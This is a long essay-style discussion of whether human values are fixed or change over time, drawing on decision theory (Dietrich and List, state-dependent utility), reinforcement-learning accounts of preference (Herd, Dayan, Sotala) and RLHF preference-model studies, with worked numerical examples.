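John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) argue in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* that people are unsure even about what they value now. Someone who says she thought she wanted a thing until she tried it is admitting that she had a false belief about her own values. Because such remarks are so common, Wentworth and Lorell think people have beliefs about their values and keep correcting those beliefs.

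It isn't obvious where the corrections come from, since facts about the outside world don't establish what anyone should want. Wentworth and Lorell connect this with a puzzle about reward, roughly the brain's signal that something is good or bad. Reward seems to shape what people care about, but it isn't the same as what they care about. They propose that reward is evidence about values, and that people respond to it as they do to any other evidence. Millgram held a similar view of pleasure, but he took it as evidence of what is worth wanting.

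Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. A man tries it, enjoys it and concludes that he values it. Then someone tells him that he is eating ant larvae. He pictures them squirming, feels disgust and lowers his estimate of how much he values the dish. Someone else tells him it is healthy, and because he already believes that he values health, he raises his estimate again without any new reward. Finally he reflects that any insect in his mouth would disgust him, whatever he valued, so he partly discounts the disgust, an inference statisticians call "explaining away".

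To put numbers on the last step, suppose he starts with a 50% probability that he values the dish. He thinks he would feel disgust 20% of the time if he valued it and 80% of the time if he didn't, so feeling disgust lowers the probability to 20%. Then he remembers his aversion to insects and changes those figures to 60% and 90%. The probability is now 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9), or 40%, so the disgust still counts against the dish, but not by much.

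Several commenters on the post objected that none of this shows there are fixed values to discover. One argued that a person who tries something and is disappointed has learned about the thing, not about his values. If he enjoys escamoles at the first mouthful, it is unclear what it would mean for him to have liked them all along. The same commenter thought that a teenager who gives up his highest ideal has matured, as a wine does in the barrel, and that the maturity was not there from the start. Another pointed out that people also say they *used* to care deeply about something, without meaning that they were mistaken.

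Another objection was that nothing determines which rewards to discount. A man who loves singing might find it meaningless while he is ill. He could say that the illness is distorting the reward signal, or that he values singing only when he is well, and both descriptions fit everything he has felt.

In the discussion, the post was defended only as a claim that the brain works *as though* there were values to learn about. Values could be like an apple in a computer-generated video. No real apple exists, but viewers can still make discoveries about the one on the screen, and if it slowly turns into a different apple, they can say that it has changed. So someone could accept everything in the post and still believe that values change. The fixed-utility model needs the further assumption that they never do, which this defence drops.

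### When different features matter

People can change their preferences without learning anything, even about themselves. In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, Dietrich and List (2009) complain that standard theory attributes every change in preference to new information and so overlooks changes that come from experience. The alternative they develop in *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) still keeps something fixed.

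They describe each option by its properties, only some of which matter to a person at a given time. Her ranking of *bundles* of properties stays fixed. Suppose she ranks the bundles for cakes in this order: sweet and healthy, healthy only, sweet only, neither. Given a choice between a sweet, unhealthy cake and an unsweetened, healthy one, she prefers the healthy cake when both properties matter to her and the sweet one when only sweetness matters. When neither property matters, she is indifferent. In another of their examples, someone who has had gallstones begins to choose food for his health and no longer cares whether it tastes rich.

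Dietrich and List derive the fixed ranking from two conditions. If two options are alike in every property that currently matters, the person must be indifferent between them. If a further property starts to matter but neither option has it, her preference between them must stay the same. Given an assumption about which sets of properties can matter together, they prove that a person meets both conditions exactly when a single ranking of bundles of properties accounts for all her changing preferences.

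Dietrich and List offer this as a departure from the standard model, but they also explain how a defender of that model could adopt it. The defender can say that people really have preferences over options as they perceive them. The ranking of bundles is then an ordinary fixed preference, and only the person's perception of the cakes varies. Dietrich and List think it is partly subjective which description is more plausible, and that psychologists may have to decide.

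They are less sympathetic to the idea that every change of preference is learning. That would require a person to have given some probability in advance to everything that later sways her. Learning also rules out possibilities permanently, which makes it hard to explain people whose preferences switch back and forth. A man fighting an alcohol addiction may refuse to enter a bar because he predicts that wine will tempt him more once he is inside. If he expected only to become better informed, he would have no reason to stay away.

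### What would count against a fixed function?

We can always find a fixed utility function that fits a change of taste. For Joan's new fondness for wet walks, the function can assign 0 to "a wet walk without a month's practice" and 5 to "a wet walk after a month's practice". We can do the same for any record of choices by treating each occasion as unique, then assigning 1 to whatever the person chose and 0 to whatever she turned down. This method would work just as well if she had made the opposite choice every time, so we learn nothing about Joan from the fact that some fixed function fits her choices.

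In Mises Daily in 2001, Gene Callahan accused Stigler and Becker of defining changes of taste out of existence by relabelling them as changes in "consumption capital", their term for accumulated skill. This kind of reinterpretation can be applied widely. Stigler and Becker extend it to advertising, which they say makes people believe that a necklace will bring them more prestige without changing how much they want prestige. Dabbs (2021), in *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, even treats virtue as a kind of human capital, a tool rather than a taste. Stigler and Becker concede that they can't prove their thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by how much it helps to explain. That is a reasonable request, but the thesis has to rule something out to count as an explanation.

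Their model does rule out a few things. It predicts that a rise in price will greatly reduce consumption by people with a beneficial addiction, such as music, but hardly affect consumption by people with a harmful one, such as heroin. We could also measure Joan's skill separately from her listening, by checking whether she can follow a theme or hear a wrong note. *Demand* cites an Italian survey in which people who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while non-musicians kept mostly to popular music. This fits the skill model, though people with broad tastes may also be more likely to take up an instrument. The model is harder to apply to the caffeine trial, because drinking lemonade doesn't seem to teach anyone a skill.

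Another test is whether people would welcome a new taste. The formula in Joan's example scores her first year at 38 and her second at 42, so she should welcome a free pill that gave her a trained ear at once. She should be just as glad of a safe, free pill that made her better at enjoying anything else. But many people would refuse one that made them adore slot machines, even if they knew they would never lose money. A defender of the fixed utility function can add a term for the kind of person Joan wants to be, but with each such addition the model rules out less behaviour.

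Kreps's conditions also restrict which menus Joan can prefer. If adding steak to a menu with fish is worth nothing to her, adding it to a menu with fish and soup must also be worth nothing. But this restricts only her booking, not what she orders on the night. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, consider the two stages together and work out when people's later choices match the tastes they anticipated. Suppose that in January Joan wouldn't give up anything to add steak to a menu that already has fish, but in April she longs for steak. Then her April taste was not among those she anticipated in January. Daniel's love of walking may have been like this, since he seems not to have expected it.

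If people are learning about fixed values, they can't rationally expect to change their minds in a particular direction. Suppose Daniel thinks there is an 80% chance that a year of walking will convince him, correctly, that he has always valued walking for its own sake, and a 20% chance that it will convince him he never has. Then he should already be 80% confident that he values it. Yet people often say that they don't care for something now but expect to in time. Schmidtz's broccoli eater, for example, sets out to acquire a taste he doesn't yet have, expecting to succeed. His plan makes sense if values can change, but not if his values are fixed and he is only learning about them.

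Dietrich and List defend their model against the charge that it could explain anything. For example, if at most three properties can matter at once, a person can sort her options into no more than eight levels, because there are only eight combinations of three properties. A more interesting restriction is that a property can't count against an option at one time and in its favor at another. Joan hated the sound of rain on her hood on her first wet walk, but liked it a month later. If the sound mattered to her both times and nothing else that mattered had changed, no fixed ranking of bundles of properties fits both reactions. Many acquired tastes seem to work this way, since people who come to love black coffee still notice that it is bitter.

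A defender can nearly always find some other property that has started to matter to Joan, such as having the hills to herself. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, considers someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. If the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one, we could say that the cup's colour is what matters and still predict the right choice. Schwarz finds no informative account in Dietrich and List of what makes a property matter. We would need to find out separately which property does, perhaps by changing the cups.

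So a fixed function can describe every change of taste, but only if it is flexible enough to describe anything. The more specific versions are probably right about some changes. Practice does make people better at hearing music, and someone who books a table in January often knows that she might want either dish. But it would be surprising if one of these versions also explained the slot machines, the lemon drink and the rain on Joan's hood.

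### Can choices separate belief from utility?

The fixed-utility model depends on our ability to tell beliefs from utilities. This is difficult when utility is *state-dependent*, meaning the same prize is worth more in some circumstances than in others. The economist Lasse Mononen gives the example of health insurance, where the circumstance is the buyer's health. Salt was likewise worth more to the rats whose sodium had run low.

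Suppose Joan and her sister are offered lunch at a pub on the hill.

| | Chance of rain | Worth of lunch if wet | Chance × worth | Chance of dry | Worth of lunch if dry | Chance × worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 9 | 4.5 |
| Her sister | 25% | 20 | 5 | 75% | 6 | 4.5 |

A probability of 0.5 with a utility of 10 contributes as much to expected utility as a probability of 0.25 with a utility of 20. Suppose Joan gives rain a probability of 0.5 and the sister gives it 0.25. If everything is worth twice as much to the sister as to Joan when it rains, and two-thirds as much when it's dry, they will make the same choice between any two gambles on the weather. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* gives a general way to change probabilities and utilities without changing any choice among gambles. For each state, we divide all the utilities by a positive number,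 which can differ between states, and multiply the state's probability by the same number. We then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Savage's theory assigns a person unique probabilities because it assumes that a prize has the same utility in every state. Joan's neighbour has to assume the same about the stake when he offers her a bet on rain. If ten pounds is worth more to her when she is cold and wet, he will misjudge how likely she thinks rain is. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-Dependent Utilities*, add that the "unique" probability depends on which prize we treat as constant in value. If taxis cost twice as much in the rain, ten pounds and a taxi ride can't both be worth the same in all weathers, so the probability we get depends on which one we treat as constant.

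Beliefs are hardest to separate from utilities when the uncertain states are a person's own future tastes. Sadowski (2013) notes that neither Kreps nor Dekel and colleagues can separate beliefs from tastes. Joan's bookings fit a 50% chance of favouring fish, worth 10 to her, but they also fit a 25% chance with fish worth 20, if the other numbers change to match. Suppose that after her month of walking she gives up more than before to keep her Saturdays free for the hills. She may think she is more likely to feel like walking, or she may expect to get more out of it when she does. The first is a change in belief and the second could be a change in utility, but her decisions about Saturdays fit both.

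Economists have looked for further evidence that would separate the two, usually by holding something else constant. Dekel and colleagues suggest using money. Joan may not know what she will feel like eating, but if she knows that money will mean the same to her whatever her mood, we can use it as a scale to compare her moods. This works only if at least one of her values stays fixed. Ahn and Sarver use her later choices. If the same dinner were repeated many times, and she ordered fish on half the nights and had correctly foreseen this, her probability was 50%, not 25%.

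Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, compares how often people choose each option when they have less information and when they have more. This comparison could expose bias in medical advice or loan approvals. But the theory assumes that signals affect beliefs and not tastes, according to UC Irvine's notice for a talk on it, *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016). That assumption is reasonable for a bank reading a credit report, but in Joan's case it presupposes an answer to our question, since a month of walking might be a signal that changes tastes.

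A bet on something the person doesn't care about can also help. Suppose Joan knows that her barometer falls on half of all days. The neighbour offers her a bet on whether it will fall, to be called off unless it rains. She can win or lose this bet only in the rain, so her odds don't depend on how much more money is worth to her when she is wet. They show that she gives the barometer an 80% chance of falling if it rains. A similar bet, called off unless it stays dry, gives 40%. Her probability of rain must then be 25%, because 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. If she gave rain a 50% chance, she would expect the barometer to fall on 60% of days. This method works for rain because anyone can see whether it is raining. A bet that is called off unless Joan has a particular taste is harder to settle.

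In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) argues that we can identify people's beliefs even when they can't influence the events they are betting on. This contradicts a common view that such influence is necessary. For instance, we might learn how much Joan minds rain from what she would pay to prevent it. In another paper from the same year, Baccelli argues that influence isn't enough in general. In earlier work on betting, he concludes that any complete solution has to draw on preferences that go beyond actual choices, such as preferences between hypothetical options.

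For Joan, that means asking her questions. Each Friday for several months, we could ask how likely she is to feel like a walk the next day and how much she expects to enjoy it if she does, then compare her answers with a diary of what happened. If the chance stayed the same while her enjoyment rose, we would have some reason to think her utilities had changed, though we would still need to check whether she had only become better at walking in the rain. Such reports can be wrong, as the people who thought they just liked lemon show. But an economist who accepts only Joan's choices as evidence can't object that only her beliefs changed, because he can't distinguish a change in her beliefs from a change in her utilities.

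## Is a felt value a learned estimate of future reward?

If Joan's choices can't show whether her beliefs or her utilities have changed, we might ask how a brain could store what she wants. The most developed answer comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an animal or a machine can learn to act well by trial and error. On this view, many things attract a learner because it has come to expect reward from them. Its wants could then change with each experience while what it finds rewarding stays the same.

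### How a situation acquires value

A reinforcement learner is always in some situation, such as a position on a Go board. It takes an action, such as placing a stone, which leads to another situation, perhaps partly by chance. It also receives reward, a number that measures how well things are going at that moment. Its task is to accumulate as much reward as it can over time. In Go, the reward can be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, including every move before the end.

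A reward that arrives so late is hard to learn from. Mina may make a hundred moves before she finds out that she has lost, and she can't tell from the loss which moves caused it. The usual solution is a value estimate, written V(s), a prediction of the total future reward from situation *s* if the learner keeps acting as she usually does. With a reward of 1 for winning, V(s) is an estimate of Mina's chance of winning from that position.

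Temporal-difference learning improves each estimate by comparing it with the next one:

V(s) becomes V(s) + a[r + gV(s′) − V(s)]

Here *s* is the present situation, *s′* is the next one, and *r* is any reward received on the way. The learning rate *a*, between 0 and 1, controls how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor *g*, also between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less unless it is set to 1. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which measures how much better or worse things look one step later.

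Suppose Mina values a position at 0.50, and it leads to one that she values at 0.70. There is no immediate reward, *a* is 0.1 and *g* is 1. The prediction error is 0 + 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, so her estimate for the earlier position rises to 0.52. If the same thing happens in every game, the estimate reaches 0.63 after ten games. Her aim of winning has not changed, but she is now more drawn to the position.

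Each estimate is updated using the one after it, so value spreads backwards from the end of the game. Mina can come to like a shape she makes on the tenth move even when she isn't thinking about how the game will end. This makes precise the commenter's remark that a feeling for elegant moves is useful and updates with experience.

Something similar seems to happen in brains. In *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022), the neuroscientist Peter Dayan cites substantial evidence that bursts of activity in at least some dopamine neurons signal the prediction error. When a light comes on exactly three seconds before a hungry mouse gets a food pellet, the mouse's brain gradually starts releasing dopamine at the light and stops releasing it at the pellet. If food follows the light only half the time, the light produces about half as much dopamine, and so does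 the food when it comes. The rule predicts this because the light raises the estimate from 0 to 0.5, and a pellet worth 1 then exceeds that estimate by 0.5.

### Herd's proposal

Seth Herd, who has built computer models of the dopamine system, describes the red light experiment in his post *Human preferences as RL critic values*. Many reinforcement learning (RL) systems have an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates value and uses those estimates to train the actor. Herd suggests that human preferences are largely the output of a critic. On his account, when someone says that she values freedom, thinking of freedom triggers a release of dopamine, just as the light does in the mouse.

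The proposal covers small aims as well as large ones. A programmer who has broken a problem into pieces comes to want to finish the piece she is working on. Herd thinks this want may differ from her love of freedom only in how much value the critic assigns and in which contexts. If so, the distinction between ends and means debated in the exchange might not correspond to any division in the brain.

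Herd says he is extrapolating, because the precise recordings come from animals predicting simple rewards a few seconds ahead, and nobody has comparable data on people thinking about abstractions. Some indirect evidence supports the extrapolation. Brain scans show activity that matches dopamine release when people receive money or social rewards, and monkeys release dopamine when they are about to learn how much water is coming, even when knowing won't get them more water.

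The proposal faces another difficulty. If merely thinking of freedom produced a reward signal, people could reward themselves by daydreaming and never do anything. Herd replies that a critic could learn to tell an idle thought from a plan that is likely to work. Rodents learn a comparable distinction when they learn that a red light doesn't predict food if a blue light comes on with it.

A commenter raised a more serious objection: heroin would excite his reward system enormously, but it is wrong to say that he prefers it. Herd answered that people who avoid heroin are also predicting what comes afterwards, such as years of stealing to pay for the next dose, and the critic assigns that life a very low value. The commenter thought that everything he had lived through had stored the aversion in the actor, so someone who examined only his reward circuits would get his values wrong. Herd agreed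 that the actor controls much of what people do, but pointed out that the critic had trained it.

The exchange weakens Herd's proposal but doesn't refute it. A person who has never tried heroin can't have learned its value by temporal-difference learning alone, since that rule requires experience of what follows. She must also use a model of how the world works to imagine an outcome before she evaluates it. So her preferences depend on that model as well as on the critic.

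### Why would a prediction feel like a value?

Estimates such as weather forecasts don't feel like anything, so it is unclear why an estimate of future reward should feel like love. The philosopher Peter Carruthers suggests an answer in *Liking versus Wanting*, a draft he has since abandoned because it overlapped with earlier work. His answer concerns *valence*, the positive or negative side of any feeling, from grief to the enjoyment of a game. He thinks valence represents value, in roughly the way that vision represents colour, whereas many people think of it as a pleasant or unpleasant sensation. Someone who enjoys an activity experiences it as good to some degree, and she can do this without applying the concept "good", just as she can see a shade of green that she has no word for.

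On this view, people often decide by imagining their options and noticing how good or bad each one feels. Valence gives them a common scale for comparing options as different as a wet walk and a film. If valence also carries the critic's estimate, as Herd's proposal would suggest, Joan would experience the estimate as the hill looking inviting, rather than as a prediction about herself.

Carruthers also argues that the brain can adopt a goal directly, without any feeling that the result would be good, as when an addict pursues a drug he no longer expects to enjoy. The addict isn't just acting from habit, because he will take the drug in a new way if the usual way isn't available. If Carruthers is right, people can learn goals from reward without feeling that those goals are good, so a felt value must be more than an estimate of reward.

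Kaj Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, comes closer to treating the two as the same. He wanted a definition that an AI system could use to learn human values, and he found the standard notion of a preference inadequate, partly because it doesn't account for how values change. He proposes that human values are concepts that group situations in which a person has received reward. The brain marks such a concept with *affect*, a good or bad feeling, and the person then values the concept and the situations associated with it for their own sake.

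Sotala's best evidence is that feelings spread the way value estimates do. Someone who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, later become anxious about occasions when a friend might suggest one, and then about whatever leads to those occasions. The fear moves backwards one step at a time, like the value of a Go position. Feelings about a concept also predict what people do and support. In an American survey that Sotala cites, the feelings people associated with nuclear power predicted whether they supported it, even after accounting for their general worldview.

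He concedes that the framework is too loose to make new predictions. He also focuses on liking rather than wanting because his intuition is that people care most about the values they enjoy. That intuition is a reasonable basis for choosing what an AI system should respect, but it isn't evidence about how the brain stores values.

### A first draft of long-run value

Dayan proposes that liking is an early guess at a thing's long-run worth, and that the brain can later cancel this guess. Food, for example, matters to an animal for its nutritional value, but digestion is slow, and the animal may have done many other things by the time the nutrients arrive. A sweet taste is available at once and is usually a good sign of that value.

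The cancelling works through a technique called potential-based shaping. Let φ(s) be the guess about a situation, such as how sweet the food in one's mouth is. Dayan adds the change in φ to the prediction error, here with no discount:

prediction error = r + [φ(s′) − φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

Suppose Joan tries a very sweet drink that contains no nutrients. At the first sip, φ goes from 0 to 2, which adds 2 to the error. When digestion ends, φ goes back to 0, which subtracts 2. Since the two changes cancel, the sweetness can speed up learning but can't permanently alter what Joan learns.

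With a learning rate of 0.4, and only one step between sipping and digesting, the first drink raises the value of choosing the drink from 0 to 0.80, and the second raises it to 0.96. By then Joan has begun to learn that the sip leads to nothing, so the third drink lowers the value to 0.86 and the fourth to 0.69. With more drinks, it eventually returns to 0.

Dayan simulated three flavours with a longer delay:

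| Flavour | Early guess from taste | True nutritional worth | What happens to its learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sweet but nourishing | 0 | 2 | Rises late, ends highest |
| Sweet but empty | 2 | 0 | Rises fast, then falls to 0 |
| Moderately sweet and nourishing | 1 | 1 | Rises fast and stays |

As far as he knew, nobody had run this experiment on animals, so the table shows what his theory predicts. Fructose is a known exception to the general pattern. It can taste sweeter than glucose and is useful to the body, but it apparently produces little wanting after digestion.

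The theory explains why someone might love a thing at first and then lose interest while still finding it pleasant. The lemon drink in the caffeine trial is harder to explain, because people came to like it more. Dayan kept φ fixed in his simulations, but he acknowledges that liking can change too. For example, someone who is sick after a meal may find the food disgusting from then on, even if it didn't make her ill. Nourishing food also comes to taste better to animals, but this change is small compared with the change in how strongly they want it. Researchers once expected animals to learn about nutrition entirely through such changes in taste.

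### Beauty as better perception

Dayan and the psychologist Aenne Brielmann have applied similar reasoning to beauty, where no food arrives at the end. They start from the idea that an animal benefits from a sensory system that is good at processing whatever it is likely to meet. Looking at something can improve that fit, and on their theory the improvement is what the viewer likes. As Dayan summarises it, the theory amounts to this:

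liking = φ after looking − φ before looking

φ = the sum, over everything one might see, of p × log q

Here *p* is the probability that the viewer will see a thing in future, and *q* is the probability her sensory system assigns to it. The sum is high when the system is well prepared for what she will see. We can use base-2 logarithms, so the log of 1/2 is −1, the log of 1/4 is −2, and the log of 1/8 is −3.

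Suppose Mina expects half the Go shapes she meets to be familiar and half to be of a new kind. Her eye assigns a probability of 1/2 to the familiar kind, 1/8 to the new kind, and the remaining 3/8 to shapes that nobody plays any more. So φ is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−3) = −2. Whichever kind she sees next, she will then expect more of it, so suppose its *p* rises from 50% to 60%.

| What Mina sees | What her eye learns | φ afterwards | Liking |
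|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar shape | Nothing | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−3) = −1.8 | +0.2 |
| A new shape | Nothing | 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × (−3) = −2.2 | −0.2 |
| A new shape | Its *q* doubles to 1/4 | 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × (−2) = −1.6 | +0.4 |

Mina likes the familiar shape because she reads it easily, and she likes the new one only if looking at it teaches her something. Psychologists had usually treated ease and learning as rival explanations of beauty, but both follow from the formula. The formula also fits the finding that inexperienced viewers came to like difficult portraits only by evaluating them. Once Mina can read a shape perfectly and expects to see nothing else, another look changes nothing, so she should feel no liking, much like boredom.

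The theory explains momentary pleasure better than lasting attachment. For example, someone who has learned all she can from a painting may still want it on her wall. Dayan himself says it is less clear how, or whether, the brain represents wanting in the case of beauty.

### Judging how well things are going

If people's preferences reflect value estimates, they should judge a stretch of someone's behaviour by where it leads as well as by the reward collected along the way. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In one of their illustrations, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another has just scraped the wall in escaping a crash. The first car has lost nothing so far, but most people would prefer the second car's behaviour.

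They measure the difference with a quantity called regret:

regret = V(start) − [reward collected + V(end)]

Here V is calculated assuming the best possible play from then on. A traveller six steps from home who loses one point per step has V(start) = −6. If she takes two steps towards home, she loses 2 points and is four steps away, so her regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. If she takes two steps in the wrong direction, she also loses 2 points but is eight steps away, so her regret is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. The two stretches are equally good if only the reward collected is counted. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives the same two scores for a similar example.

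Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, where each move slightly lowered the score, reaching the destination added 50 and hitting a sheep subtracted 50. The players then compared pairs of short journeys. After excluding those who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these preferences better than the reward collected did.

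Knox and colleagues describe regret as a measure of how good the decisions were, but their game couldn't show whether people were judging the decisions or the prospects they led to. Nothing in it happened by chance, so good decisions always led to better prospects. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the two explanations are equivalent in such a game in their 2026 paper on training AI systems with human preferences, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In either case, people's judgements depended on something like V. But the experimenters had supplied the rewards, as sums of money, so the result concerns how people reason about a goal they have been given and doesn't show that their own loves are value estimates.

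The 2026 study also found that training can change how people judge. The researchers taught ten people to calculate regret and ten to calculate the reward collected, and used ten more as a control. Both trained groups then judged journeys in the same game more as they had been taught. In a new game involving a spaceship, only the people taught to add up rewards still applied their training. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired the other group, and that people's judgments follow regret fairly closely even without training.

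The rewards that defined the game stayed the same throughout. So a person's stated preferences can shift because she applies her values in a new way, even if the values themselves haven't changed. Anyone who wants to show that Joan's tastes have changed has to rule this out too.

### Is reward the fixed end?

Suppose Herd is right and the brain's rule for producing reward never changes. Then Joan's liking for wet walks is a belief, built into her feelings, about how much reward will follow. A defender of the fixed-utility model could say that this restates the model, with total reward as the fixed utility and felt values as beliefs about it.

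However, reward doesn't seem to be that steady. In a footnote, Herd mentions that dopamine responses scale with recent experience. If an animal has never had more than four pellets at a time, four pellets produce a large response, but if it has sometimes had ten, four produce only about four-tenths as much. He concludes that people aren't maximising any single quantity, because what counts as a large reward depends on what they have already had. The defender could count the history as part of the outcome, but we have seen that outcomes defined this way can fit any behaviour.

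Homeostatic reinforcement learning, a theory by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, gives her a better reply. The environment doesn't label food or water as good, so the body has to do it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the body has set points, such as an ideal level of water, and that reward is movement towards them:

reward = distance from the set point before − distance after

Suppose Daniel's set point for water is 10 and his level is 4 when he comes home from the hill. A drink that adds 3 units reduces his distance from the set point from 6 to 3, for a reward of 3. If he were already at 10, the same drink would take him to 13, for a reward of −3. His desire for water changes from hour to hour, but his set point stays the same. The rats that suddenly wanted salt fit this pattern well.

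It is much harder to find a set point for walking, or for Go. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, argue that for goals like these, the goal itself determines what counts as reward. If one skier is trying to find her friends and another on the same slope is trying to win a slalom race, reaching the finish quickly rewards only the racer. How satisfied runners feel after a marathon depends on the times they had aimed for. People can even adopt a meaningless new outcome as a goal on the spot, and then learn from it as though it were a reward.

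Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that this makes their theory circular. In their theory, people choose goals based on value, but a goal helps determine what a person finds valuable. They think people may really work this way. Someone who sets out to learn the birds on the hill finds each new bird rewarding, which raises the value of the goal and makes him more likely to set himself another like it. An interest could grow this way, and they suggest that an addiction could too.

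If they are right, reward can't serve as the fixed end, because it changes when goals do. The defender might reply that people still always find it rewarding to reach their goals, whatever those are. But we learn almost nothing from this about what anyone will want, just as we learn almost nothing from being told that people desire whatever is worth having. A stronger reply is that goals must originally get their value from somewhere, and Molinaro and Collins do trace some of it to the body's set points. But they also list imitation, curiosity and goals people adopt for no particular reason, so bodily needs are at most one source among several.

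### How a person divides the possibilities

So far we have assumed that a learner already has a list of situations to attach values to. People actually have to decide which differences between situations matter, and those decisions affect what they learn.

Suppose Daniel has enjoyed four walks to different degrees:

| | Birds about | No birds |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 10 | 4 |
| Dull | 8 | 2 |

If he sorts his walks by the weather, he learns that sunny ones are worth 7 on average and dull ones 5. If he sorts them by birds, he learns that walks with birds are worth 9 and walks without them 3. On a dull morning, he can hear birds outside, and staying in with a book is worth 6. He stays in if he sorts by weather and goes out if he sorts by birds, even though he has had the same rewards and experiences in both cases.

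The philosopher Sara Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that such divisions are themselves part of what a person values. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer sees any significance in separating meat and dairy, but she still plans lunch by asking whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked instead whether she wanted something spicy, she might eat a different lunch. She also still thinks of a day as ending at sunset. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and partly retains her old values.

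Aronowitz argues that a person's way of dividing things up has sources besides her values. For instance, when French and German speakers watched films and pressed a key whenever a new event began, the French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, apparently because French tends to use a new verb at that point. Redrawing all these boundaries whenever one's values changed would also take a lot of effort. By contrast, an engineer designing a robot to get through hedge mazes could decide what to reward and then work out which map would serve the robot best. A robot for trimming hedges would instead need a map that showed their height.

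She restricts the argument to limited creatures like us. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, how desirable an act is doesn't depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities, so an ideal agent in his theory could have no values hidden in that division. She knows of no experiment that has looked for old values in how people like Masha now divide things up.

Aronowitz also thinks that these divisions can give people reasons to change what they consciously care about. Zaid doesn't care about birds, but he spends so much time with a brother who does that he starts sorting the world as his brother would. On her view, he now has some reason to start caring about birds, because doing so would make his values more coherent. She isn't sure that readers will find this intuitive. One objection is that if the brother sold shoes, and Zaid had picked up a habit of sorting people by shoe size, he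 would have no reason to start caring about feet. The habit might well lead him to notice something worth caring about, but then his reason to care would be what he noticed, not the habit.

Even without the claim about ambivalence, Aronowitz's argument challenges the idea that a felt value is *just* an estimate of reward. Daniel's four walks produced two different sets of estimates, so to know what he values, we would also need to know how he sorts his mornings. Buying a bird guide can change how he sorts them.

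### Would Daniel drop a love that is only a forecast?

Suppose Daniel reads Herd's post and comes to believe that his love of the hill is his brain's estimate of the reward that will follow from going there. It might seem that he should then treat that love like a weather forecast, as useful for planning but nothing to be attached to.

He has no reason to do so unless he cares about what the forecast predicts. Mina does care, at least in part. She wants to win, so if she learns that a shape she finds elegant tends to lose, she has a reason to distrust her taste. But reward in the technical sense is a signal in Daniel's brain, and he may not care about that signal. Suppose a safe, free drug would give him far more of it for the rest of his life than the hill would. If he wanted the hill only as a way to get reward, he should take the drug and stay at home. Many people would refuse the drug.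 Reward may explain how Daniel came to love the hill, but it doesn't follow that he goes there to get it.

This is also the best answer to the claim that felt values may change but the total reward they estimate is still a fixed utility function. A utility function has to match what the person prefers. If Daniel turns down the drug while knowing exactly how much reward it would bring, total reward isn't his utility function, even if the rule that produces reward never changes.

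Whatever he thinks of the proposal, it implies that his love of walks should fade gradually if they stop producing any reward. Suppose he values a walk at 10 and the learning rate is 0.1. Each unrewarded walk then lowers the estimate by a tenth of its current value, and after seven walks it is below 5. Being told that the reward has gone may not change the estimate, because it changes through experience, whereas an ordinary belief about the walks could change as soon as he heard the news.

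The same reasoning may explain why people don't usually guard such loves against change. A system that learns to predict reward improves when its estimates are corrected, so it would have no reason to protect the old ones. But Daniel himself might still want to protect his love of the hill, for the same reason that the woman who wanted to see a cathedral finished should refuse the pill.

Some loves don't seem to fade in this way. Sotala distinguishes intrinsic values, which last even if their original source of reward disappears, from instrumental ones, which lose their appeal. But a value that was simply an estimate of future reward should also lose its appeal when the reward disappears, so he needs another explanation for why intrinsic values last. Perhaps the loved thing has become rewarding in itself, as Molinaro and Collins would expect of a goal. That might explain how Daniel could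 go on loving the hill after his doctor had lost interest in it. This explanation is harder to apply to Frankfurt's unconditional love for his children. If he was right about himself, years of bad experience would not have corrected that love, and it is hard to see what reward the love could have been an estimate of.

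## Why would a limited mind have many ends instead of one?

In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved that chess has a settled result if both sides play perfectly. Either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force a draw. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes a game between two perfect reasoners who care only about winning. They would know the result before the first move, so one would resign at once or they would agree to a draw.

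If both players play perfectly, the result of Go is also fixed, at least under rules that stop a game from repeating forever. To a perfect reasoner who wanted only to win, every position would be worth either 1 (a win) or 0 (a loss). Mina's feeling that a position is promising, worth perhaps 0.6, helps her only because she can't calculate to the end of the game.

This explains why Mina needs to *judge* good shape, but not why she would love it. She could have winning as her only end, and many estimates of what leads to it. So we still need a reason why a limited mind would do better with several ends.

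One reason a limited mind might have many ends is that separate ends take little memory to store. *Bounded Rationality* describes a robot that represents the world with 50 yes-or-no facts and cares about 20 of them. If the worth of each fact could depend on all the others, the robot would have to store more than a million values, one for every combination of the 20. If it values each fact separately and adds up the values, it needs to store only 40, two for each fact.

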